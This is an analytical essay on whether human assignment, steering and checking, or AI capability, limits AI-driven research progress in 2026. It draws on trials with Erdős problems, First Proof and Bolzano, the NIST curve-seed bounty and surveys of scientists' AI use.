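# Whether human direction, rather than AI capability, now limits scientific progress with AI agents

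## What the claim says and how to test it

During 2026, AI systems began to settle open research problems in large numbers, most visibly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens solved within a few months, some by AI alone and some by people with heavy AI help. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in November. Some observers conclude that AI systems are now good enough and that people are holding science back. In their view, progress depends on whether people put an AI to work on a given problem, keep it on a useful track and find out whether its answer is right. This would mean that a research institute that wants faster progress should give AI more problems today and worry less about getting a better model next year.

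### Agents and the people who direct them

An agent is an AI model that is given a goal and some tools, then plans and acts over many steps without an instruction for each. The tools are mostly ordinary, such as the web search, database queries and scripts listed in *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026). An agent that can run scripts can write a short program to do a hard calculation, while a language model without tools would have to work out the result in text.

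Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Companies sell access to some and keep others in-house. A model's capability is what it can do on a task when set up properly and given enough computing power.

Human direction consists of assignment and steering. Assignment is deciding to put an agent to work on a particular problem. Steering is what a person tells the agent during the work, for instance to drop an approach that isn't working. Checking is finding out whether the result is right, which a computer, a reader or an experiment can do. All three take human attention, meaning the working time people have for them.

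Projects vary enormously in how much assignment and steering they need. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on hundreds of open mathematical problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, which is assignment with almost no steering. But a bare prompt can hide a lot of human work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation group METR, warns that expertise may lie in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

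### Three versions of the claim

People who say that humans are now the limit often mean different things by it.

One meaning of the claim, the assignment version, is that agents could solve many more problems than anyone has given them. A mild form of it appears in MICDE's *A proposed public registry* (2026), a University of Michigan proposal for a public list of open scientific problems. The list is modeled on the collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which now has 1,217 entries online and has given AI efforts definite targets. This form is mild because the proposal's own figures show that agents need more than assigned problems. One large effort tried 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars each and solved 9 of them, or 2.5%.

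The mathematician Terence Tao comes closer to the strong claim. In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) calls the identification of a promising problem the "scarce and precious resource" of the moment. But he worries that the mere rumor that someone is working on a problem can set off a mass of AI-powered effort, which flattens the problem before the original project has matured. This is almost the opposite of agents having too few assignments. Tao adds that problems too hard for AI certainly still exist. The economist Ajay Agrawal similarly says that asking the question is now the most valuable part of research, in Zhang Jiaxin (2026), *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

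The strongest form of the claim would be that today's agents could already do most of the remaining work, and that only a shortage of assignments prevents them. This form has no obvious single source and combines weaker statements like these.

The attention version of the claim is that people cannot steer or check agents as fast as the agents work. Lotz and Wenzel hold this view and place the current bottleneck in checking, because people can check AI results "only to a very limited extent". For example, an agent can find 10 to 50 references in a ten-minute literature search, but somebody still has to read them. They add that complex agents produce records of reasoning steps and tool calls that are too long for anyone to review. Lotz and Wenzel base their view on a reading of the literature with a focus on pathology, and they did not measure how long results wait to be checked. Google DeepMind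 also wrote in July 2026 of a new validation bottleneck in science.

The judgment version holds that only people can judge what is worth doing. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) states this most firmly. Braverman argues that agents can now produce valid proofs at scale, but that most theorems have no direct practical use and their importance comes from the value people assign to them. Agents may help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to us". Braverman calls the point categorical, so better models would not change it.

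An older argument sounds similar but is about what models can do. Battleday and Gershman (2024) called solving a problem that experts have already specified the "easy problem" of science, and coming up with the problem the "hard problem", which they held was beyond the algorithms of the time. In a February round-up, Anthropic (2026) relayed a similar observation from the makers of First Proof, a test that uses research questions with unpublished answers, that most research consists of working out what the question is. If agents choose problems badly because they lack research taste, the skill of telling which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, then they lack a capability and people are making up for it. A better model could remove that limit, but Braverman's position would still hold.

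### Other candidates for the limit

Four rival answers put the limit somewhere else.

AI capability is the obvious alternative to human direction as the limit. *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay from 2025, accepts that the hard part in business is telling the model what one wants, but makes an exception for mathematics. The one problem that AI models failed at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad contained everything needed to solve it, so they failed because they lacked capability.

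In laboratory science, the bottleneck may be experiments. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, cites a survey of 637 American and British researchers, who reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, while nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In medicine, clinical trials and regulation add further delay, and Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects them to matter more than ever.

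Computing power may matter most for the hardest problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) infer that the deepest result in OpenAI's October release, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, took far more than the usual few hours of computing.

The fourth candidate is tools and data. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main bottleneck is "no longer model capability alone" but a lack of environments in which agents can act. Most scientific software and laboratory equipment was designed for people to use. Interfaces differ between programs, hidden settings persist, and a small change in a file format stops later steps from working. An agent can therefore make a sensible plan but fail to carry it out. Even when a run succeeds, the intermediate steps may leave no record, so nobody can replay the run, compare it with another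 or move it to a different institute. The paper calls a tool "agent-ready" when a program can call it through a stable interface, when it combines safely with other tools on stated terms, and when it leaves a trace that people can inspect and replay.

They offer as evidence eleven agents built on their own platform, which they say cut the time from start to finish by orders of magnitude. Several of the researchers work for DP Technology, the Beijing company behind the platform, so they are arguing for their own product. The agents were also introduced together with new tools, so the results don't show how much the tools contributed. The word "alone" also allows that limited capability is part of the problem. Still, the difficulty is real. Anthropic describes AI agents in biology that unintentionally mix records from two genetic databases or mistake partial genomes for complete ones. One could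 call that a tooling problem, since cleaner databases would prevent it, or a capability problem, since a more careful agent would notice. The argument is much weaker in mathematics, where an agent needs little beyond text, code and perhaps a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language).

### Testing for a binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it would raise output and adding more of any other input would not. The test is to add a little of one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether output rises, then repeat this for each of the others.

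In some cases, human checking clearly limits progress. Suppose agents produce 100 results a week, people can read only 20, and a result counts only once someone has read it. Adding agents would not increase output, and neither would a better model unless its results were quicker to read. Adding a reader would increase output immediately.

Assignment and capability do not combine in that way. They multiply. Take 1,000 open problems, of which people have put agents to work on 50, and let one attempt in ten succeed:

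solutions = attempts × success rate = 50 × 0.10 = 5

Doubling the attempts from 50 to 100 gives 100 × 0.10 = 10 solutions. Doubling the success rate from 0.10 to 0.20 gives 50 × 0.20, which is also 10. Output rises in both cases, so neither input is the only binding limit. Testing just one of them can hide this. An institute that hands out fifty more problems may conclude from the doubled output that capability was never a limit, while a company that ships a better model may conclude that capability was the only limit.

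Once agents have attempted all 1,000 problems, they have solved 100 and no untried ones are left to assign. Repeat attempts with the same model might solve a few more, and someone could add new problems, but solving many more of the original ones would take a more capable model.

OpenAI's October release is a real example. According to Leech and colleagues, the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems. Assigning problems from that list can achieve little more for now, because the model has already tried the remaining 3,600 or so, and solving them would take a better model, more computing power or some steering. But assigning another 4,000 new problems of the same difficulty should yield another 370 or so results.

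Attempts are also cheap, which the test doesn't take into account. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription. Leech and colleagues convert that, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. Failed attempts may have run longer than successful ones, so the price of an attempt could be higher. At the upper figure, fifty more attempts would cost $50,000, which is less than it would cost to double a frontier model's success rate. Funders should consider price as well as effect, because two inputs can have the same effect on output at very different prices.

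"Of the same difficulty" is a large assumption, however, because people try promising problems first. *Does AI speed up research?* makes the general point that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries and that doubling the number of researchers does not double their output. In the example, the second fifty problems might succeed at 4% where the first fifty succeeded at 10%. The extra attempts would then add 2 solutions instead of 5, for a total of 7, while doubling the success rate on the original fifty would still bring the total to 10. Better capability would therefore help more than extra attempts. How much more depends on how well people can pick promising problems. Tao's post gives some reason to think they pick poorly, since Tao sees no clear line between the problems that AI can do and the ones it cannot. If nobody can tell them apart, the second fifty are about as likely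 to be solved as the first, and doubling the attempts helps about as much as doubling the success rate.

The success rate has also risen. In January 2026, The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reported Tao's estimate that AI could then solve one to two percent of open problems. By October, OpenAI's figure was 9%. These figures cover different lists of problems, and an earlier OpenAI announcement gave 45%, so they do not establish a trend. Success rates also depend on computing power, tools and steering as well as the model. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability no longer matters.

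### What would count as evidence

A good test changes one input at a time. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test that changes AI capability. The research group runs new flagship models on a fixed collection of open problems, four times each, with a fixed limit on output per run. If later models solve more of the problems, the reason cannot be that people assigned more, because the collection stays the same.

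The assignment version needs the opposite test, in which the model stays the same and the list of problems grows. A success rate that holds up as the list gets longer would strongly support this version. Old problems that were solved the first time anyone tried a model that had been available for months would also support it. Evidence against it would be a steep drop in success after the first picks, or a finding that the problems now being solved are ones on which earlier models had failed. Unpublished failures distort this evidence, and Tao complains that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results. When an agent solves a problem within a day of being assigned it, the result makes the news, but a failure after the same effort usually does not. Reports of quick success therefore overstate the support for the assignment version unless somebody also publishes the number of attempts,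 as OpenAI did in October.

Comparisons between fields are weaker evidence. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that reported vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. The chess program Stockfish improved no faster than before over a similar period. People may have spent far more on looking for security flaws, which would support assignment as the explanation, or the models may be better at finding flaws than at improving chess programs, which would support capability. The METR note lists both explanations, along with differences in disclosure and data quality, and does not determine which is right.

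If the attention version is right, finished results will pile up unread, or agents will sit idle until a person answers them. If a team doubles its agents without getting more accepted results, but gets more after adding a reviewer, attention was the limit. Long runs that finish well from one prompt are evidence against the idea that steering agents takes too much human attention, and most of OpenAI's October results came from such runs. Proofs that a computer can verify are evidence against the same idea about checking results.

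The judgment version can be tested insofar as it is about skill. In such a test, agents would choose some problems and experts would choose others, agents would work on both sets, and specialists would rate the results without knowing who chose each problem. If the results on the experts' problems are rated much higher, human judgment is adding something that the models lack; otherwise, the claim about skill fails. No such comparison could refute Braverman, who treats the specialists' ratings as the standard itself. Braverman's point bears on the pace of research only if people take so long to decide what matters that agents have to wait.

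## Problems that were solved soon after someone assigned an agent

The best example in 2026 of a problem that seems to have stayed unsolved because nobody had asked an agent to solve it comes from cryptography. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use to sign and verify messages. Each curve came with a seed, a number that anyone can put through a hash function (a procedure that scrambles its input beyond recovery) to obtain one of the curve's coefficients. The hash was meant to show that nobody had chosen the coefficient directly. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and never explained where they came from. Some people suspected a backdoor, because the agency could in principle have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

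The best clue came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that he remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Bob and Jerry rule", but not the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a $12,288 bounty for the answer, which would triple if the winner gave it to charity.

Three years later an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, the same question and had the answer in under half an hour. The employee left out the story about the joke, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The omission mattered because the seeds did not come from a joke. A program had used the computer's clock time, in seconds, to start an ordinary random number generator, then tried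 each 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gave a usable curve. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, few enough for a computer to try every one as a starting point. Valsorda verified the claim by writing a separate program that follows the same recipe, and describes the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The recipe gives about twice as many usable seeds as the standards contain, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest.

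This case is close to what the assignment version of the claim predicts. The question had been public for a quarter of a century, a cash reward was offered for solving it, and a correct answer was easy to recognize. The solution didn't need deep mathematics, and a weaker model might have had the same idea. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) describes the search as mostly brute force, with some cleverness in choosing what to check.

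It might also have failed. The bounty gave anyone with a chatbot a reason to ask, so someone very likely did in 2024 or 2025. Those people would have had little reason to report failure. They may also have pasted in the bounty announcement, with its story about a hashed sentence, and sent the model looking for the wrong thing. In that case the employee's contribution was a better-worded assignment. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompt to public models from before October 2026, which cannot have seen the answer in training.

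It also helped that the people assigning the agents knew the subject. Steve Weis, one of the ten Anthropic employees who claimed the bounty, had earlier written a history of the seeds. He also set one of two factoring records in September. Both were for RSA challenge numbers, which are products of two large primes that solvers try to recover. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its agent Devin, and Weis reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

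The factoring records fit the assignment version less well than the seeds do. Somebody could have combined the existing software and machines earlier, but adapting a large numerical program to different hardware is difficult, and agents have only recently become good at such work. Two records within 16 days, after six years without any, could mean that the agents had just become good enough, or that the first record gave Weis the idea for the second. The idle machines also mattered, because a hobbyist with the same agent and a single graphics card would not have broken the record.

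### Famous problems and neglected ones

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 operations, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With the new method, doubling n for very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

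It is hard to believe that this problem stayed unsolved only because no one had asked an AI to solve it. As early as 2022, Google DeepMind used an AI system, AlphaTensor, to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, and plenty of people must have tried the exponent on every strong model since. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions two other famous problems for which the same is true. One is the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The other is the Jacobian conjecture. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to it that was found with Claude Fable 5.

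A problem can fall only once a model is able to solve it and someone has assigned it to such a model:

date solved = the later of (first model able to solve it, first assignment to such a model)

Suppose a model released in March can solve both a famous conjecture and a question from the last page of a forgotten paper. People try the famous conjecture on every new model, so the model solves it in March. It solves the other question in October, if that is when somebody first thinks of asking it. The date of a solution therefore depends on when models become capable enough if many people have been trying the problem, but on when someone assigns it to a model if the problem has been neglected.

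This makes famous problems a useful test, because everybody assigns them. They were solved over the course of 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved only in November, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the agents of January could already have done everything that agents did by November, the famous problems should have been solved in January. The spread of dates is therefore strong evidence that a shortage of assignments was not the only thing holding agents back.

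Many people will try a famous problem, but few will spend much on it. A company that puts a hundred times more computing power into an old conjecture than anyone before may solve it with a model hardly better than the last one. The date a problem is solved therefore depends on both capability and spending, and only a trial with a fixed budget can separate them.

### The missing failures

Announcements of quick success often leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human guidance, as Tao noted in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians (cited by Adamczewski and Bloom). It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

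Success rates drawn from published papers can be far too high, because people write papers about the problems they solved and leave failures unreported. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 717 records of open problems from papers written with AI assistance, and 510 of them (71%) carry the label "fully resolved". No systematic trial on open problems has come close to that rate. The survey presents its figures as evidence about the kinds of claims in such papers, not as a count of open problems that AI has solved.

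The same filter affects the story of the seeds. If a thousand people each gave an agent a different old puzzle and ten succeeded, articles about those ten could convincingly describe them as problems that only needed someone to ask. The articles would be accurate about those ten, but readers would also need to know about the 990 failures to judge what to expect from the next thousand attempts.

### Agents on the Erdős problems

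The first large trial that published its failures used the Erdős problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them itself and can decline to answer. After a week it had produced 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

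| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a flawed or misread version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The five new results amount to 0.7% of the list. Only two settled a whole problem, while the other three each settled one part of a multi-part problem. A later Google paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), counts four open questions as resolved. The team's experts thought none of the five results deserved its own research paper and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

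Sorting the answers took a lot of human work. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, first narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, which experts then examined closely. Even at one hour per answer, one person would need more than five working weeks to read all 212 once, or about a week for each new result. The longest and hardest step came next, which was checking whether each problem had already been solved and whether the answer addressed the question Erdős had meant. This step reduced the number of new solutions from nine to five. The answer to problem 1089 appeared in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

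According to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), calling a problem "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against reading the 13 correct answers on 700 problems as a success rate for proofs. Eight of the 13 were already in the literature, and nobody has established how many of the 700 were really open.

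The trial supports the view that, for a handful of problems, assigning an agent was enough. Feng and colleagues conclude that the ones they settled were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a similar account of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. Some already had solutions, and others, such as problem 728, were minor and were solved with known methods. But Feng and colleagues also gave Aletheia hundreds of other problems, and it solved almost none of them.

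The run over 353 Erdős problems, which had a 2.5% success rate, also looks weaker on closer inspection. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, and that some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent resolved nine statements, which belong to seven problems, and unambiguously settled only four of those problems.

### Questions from ordinary research

The Erdős problems are an unusual sample, since they range from forgotten remarks to some of the hardest questions in combinatorics. Most questions that mathematicians come across in their work never appear on such a list. First Proof, the test with unpublished answers, used ten questions from its organizers' own research. The organizers released them on 5 February 2026, with a deadline of 13 February.

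Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, pasted the ten questions unchanged into two versions of Aletheia. One version solved four and the other five. Together they solved six, by the majority verdict of the experts the team consulted. Only five of seven experts accepted one of the six proofs, and the others wanted more detail. Neither version offered a solution to the other four questions. Nobody gave the agents mathematical help, although the team used its own expertise to choose which of the two answers to put forward. One of the solved questions had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and it took about ten times as much computing as any problem the team had previously given Aletheia.

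Better models explain part of the difference between six out of ten and five out of 700, since the team had improved Aletheia after December. The choice of questions probably explains much more. Somebody had already proved every result in First Proof, so each question was certain to have an answer that people could find, whereas an Erdős problem may not have one.

First Proof may be the more relevant of the two trials for the assignment version. Its questions were typical of research, no AI company had seen them before, and an agent solved most of them within eight days of their release. Mathematicians must have many similar questions in their notes that they have never given to an agent. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a second round, in which the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and seven of ten new problems received at least one passing grade from expert referees. Because the questions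 were different, the change from six to seven is not a good measure of progress.

*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), from Prague, reports the largest test of neglected questions. Language models read papers from the preprint server arXiv, the main conferences in theoretical computer science (STOC, FOCS and SODA) and a combinatorics workshop. They picked out the open problems, searched the literature for existing solutions and wrote up each problem so that it could be understood on its own. In the Bolzano system, one copy of a model then attempted each problem, while another criticized the attempt and kept notes for the next round. Each run ended after two or four rounds, and nobody gave guidance on individual problems.

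| Source of the problems | Model | Problems | Promising answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arXiv papers | GPT-5.5 | 1,600 | 250 | about 90 |
| STOC 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier FOCS, SODA and STOC | GPT-5.6 Sol | 900 | 57 | about 40 |
| Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 880 | 137 | about 80 |

In total, Bolzano solved about 214 of 3,800 problems, or 5.6%. Most of that figure is an estimate based partly on the judgment of language models, although Zámečník and colleagues heard back from many of the papers' authors and consider it reasonable. The STOC 2026 row is stricter. It counts only the four results that the team checked carefully and the papers' authors confirmed, although the authors reviewed only the main idea for two of them. The real number could be higher, because the team didn't check the other promising answers as carefully.

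For one of the four, for example, Bolzano constructed a polynomial of degree four in two variables, with rational coefficients, that is zero or less at exactly one point, whose coordinates are not both rational. A computer that works only with fractions can therefore never write down the solution. Specialists would want to know this, but it is unlikely that many people had tried the question on every new model.

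Bolzano is the best evidence for a mild form of the assignment version. A small academic team used models built by others to work on thousands of questions that other people had left open, and got roughly 200 answers. Language models did most of the work of selecting the questions, so this took little human effort. Still, about 94% of the problems were not counted as solved. Some of those may have correct answers that the screening missed, since the team did not systematically review outputs that Bolzano had not flagged.

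### The same problems with stronger models

In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 conjectures. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose them from the 652 problems still open there, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. A solution to any of them by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean so that a computer could check it.

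Four of the five models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the conjectures. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. Since only the model changed, the difference points to capability. Two successes could be partly luck, but when the researchers repeated the attempts, Astra solved one conjecture in all six tries and the other in all four.

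GPT-5.6 Sol also ran on 1,780 of Bolzano's problems and solved about 120, or 6.7%. At that rate it would have solved four or five of Bloom's 68 conjectures, but it solved none. The comparison is rough, because Bolzano accepted proofs in ordinary language and a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Still, one would expect this result if years of human effort had already removed the easy problems from Bloom's selection, while nobody had seriously tried some of the questions at the ends of ordinary papers.

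With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more of the 68 problems. One of them, the first problem on the Erdős list, dates from 1931. The problem is to determine how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no other choice could do better by more than a constant factor. Astra found that the largest number can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2^n, so the conjecture is false. That solution cost $405, too much to count toward the benchmark score. The researchers spent over $220,000 on the five solutions and all the failures.

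Astra solved two of the three extra conjectures in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of success per attempt was one in three, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, and some problems that people abandoned after one try may need only a second. But stopping after one attempt can't explain most of Astra's failures, because 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved had two to five complete attempts each, 172 in total.

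The full Erdős list leads to a similar conclusion. At the start of 2026, 696 of its 1,179 problems were open. By August the number was 652. Bloom had added new problems in the meantime, so people and AI together must have settled more than 44, some of them only because someone found an old solution. Probably no other list of problems has received as much attention from people with AI models, yet most of it was still open, so a shortage of assignments doesn't plausibly explain why those problems remained open.

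Problem 74, the conjecture that Astra solved in all six attempts, shows how quickly this can change for a single problem. It concerns infinite networks that are almost possible to color with two colors, and the four other models had all failed on it. Astra's cheapest solution took five hours and cost $47. Once Astra existed, someone only had to ask it to solve the problem, and every better model is likely to be able to solve some problems that earlier models could not. It is therefore worth trying a list again whenever a stronger model appears, which costs roughly $20,000 for Bloom's 68 conjectures.

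## Why capable agents are not put to work on more problems

Scientists use AI a lot, but few of them hand it whole problems. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom said they used some form of AI every day. Regular use of agents is much rarer, at least in the social sciences. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey that Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran in February and March 2026 of 1,260 social scientists who work with quantitative data. While 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, can take a research idea and a dataset, write and run the analysis, and revise it after seeing the output.

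The two percentages are not quite comparable. The first includes anyone who had ever used AI for research, while the second includes only regular users of command-line agents. Someone who used an agent only through a desktop app would not be counted in the 20%.

The sample, however, probably makes the figure too high. Lyttelton and Wilmers invited researchers, from third-year doctoral students to full professors, who had a recent empirical paper. They offered a $10 gift card for the survey and, in the wider study, accounts on Claude Max, a paid subscription. The accounts attract people curious about AI, and Lyttelton and Wilmers expect that those who didn't reply use it less. The true share in the spring was therefore probably below 20%, although it may well have risen since.

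Agents at the time could already do much of the routine work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether agents could rerun the analyses in 54 published papers from the original data and code. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced 78% of the papers. Repeating an analysis is easier than designing one, but both involve much of the same programming. The agents' capability was probably not the main obstacle for the social scientists who did not use them.

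It is less clear that more use would produce more finished research. Regular users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and had started about 10% more empirical projects, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they started using agents. Lyttelton and colleagues are now running a randomized experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code, which is a much better test because it changes only their access to the agent.

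### What scientists with free access do

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists who already had access through the company's free plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which benefits from evidence that its product is useful to scientists.

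According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the plan drew more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 researchers, and a lottery among eligible applicants decided who got the first 10,000 places. The lottery was fair to applicants, but they were already interested in AI, as critics point out in Xu Yue (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. The average scientist therefore probably uses AI less than these 1,819 did. The heaviest users may also be missing, since a laboratory that already pays for the best subscription has little reason to apply. Another weakness is that software sorted the messages into categories and nobody read them to check the labels.

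Counting messages also understates how much work agents do. A scientist might send nine messages about the wording of a draft and one that sets an agent to work on a dataset overnight. Writing would then account for 90% of the messages, though most of the AI's work went into the dataset. So although the study doesn't show that scientists with access neglect agents, it does show that they put much of their own effort with AI into reading and writing. They could put some of that effort into assigning problems instead.

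### Models that outsiders cannot use

Some of the strongest models are available only inside the companies that built them, so only employees and a few invited outsiders can assign them problems. For instance, the employee who asked about the elliptic-curve seeds used an internal version of Claude. A more important example is the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic settled on 2 December 2026.

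A linear operator turns each vector in a space into another vector. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Invariant subspaces let mathematicians split a complicated operator into simpler parts. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator leaves at least one line invariant. An operator is bounded if it stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor. The open question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

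The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains how the counterexample works. It builds an operator as the limit of simpler ones, each of which extends an operator on a finite-dimensional space, with the dimension growing at every stage. The proof then supposes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction. An internal research model found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer version of the proof and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

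This problem did not stay open for lack of interest. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in a more general kind of space. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that Hilbert spaces have no counterexamples, but withdrew it when a gap appeared. Any specialist with access to a stronger model would have thought to try it on this problem.

Besides being a new model, Claude had a new result to work from. On 5 November, while working on the proof, it read a construction from a result OpenAI had released in October. That result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. Ruling those out is easier than ruling out all invariant subspaces, because an operator can have no hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks separate,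 while Claude's connects copies of the same block through small changes. Outsiders could have given a public model the October result and asked it to go further. If a public model can find the counterexample from that result without access to the published answer, then a good assignment was missing. If it fails repeatedly, the internal model's extra capability probably mattered.

The gap between the models AI companies use internally and those they release may grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing it enough to manage the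 risks. There may be good reasons for a pause, but it also hinders research, because an outside mathematician with a well-chosen problem has to use an older model or wait.

For that mathematician, restricted release has the same effect as a lack of capability. Inside the company the limit could be different, because employees have the best model but know only a small part of what specialists around the world would like to ask. They can take thousands of problems from public lists, as OpenAI did in October, but they cannot take a question that exists only in someone's notes. A company could get such questions without a general release by letting outsiders submit problems and having its employees run the model. It would keep control of the model and could refuse dangerous requests.

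### The price of long runs

For small tasks, money is hardly an obstacle. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) found that agents cost 3.4 times as much to run as chatbots on programming tasks in economics, but each additional correct answer cost only $0.02 to $1.13, depending on the model.

The survey of social scientists also makes it doubtful that price explains most of the low use. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors, who usually have more money to spend. Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, and the gap remained within the same discipline and career stage. A subscription costs everyone the same, so price alone doesn't explain this gap. Money may play some part,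 since researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, but they may also have more colleagues who can show them how to use them.

Long runs are a different matter. The cost of running a team of agents is approximately:

cost = number of agents × hours each one works × cost per agent-hour

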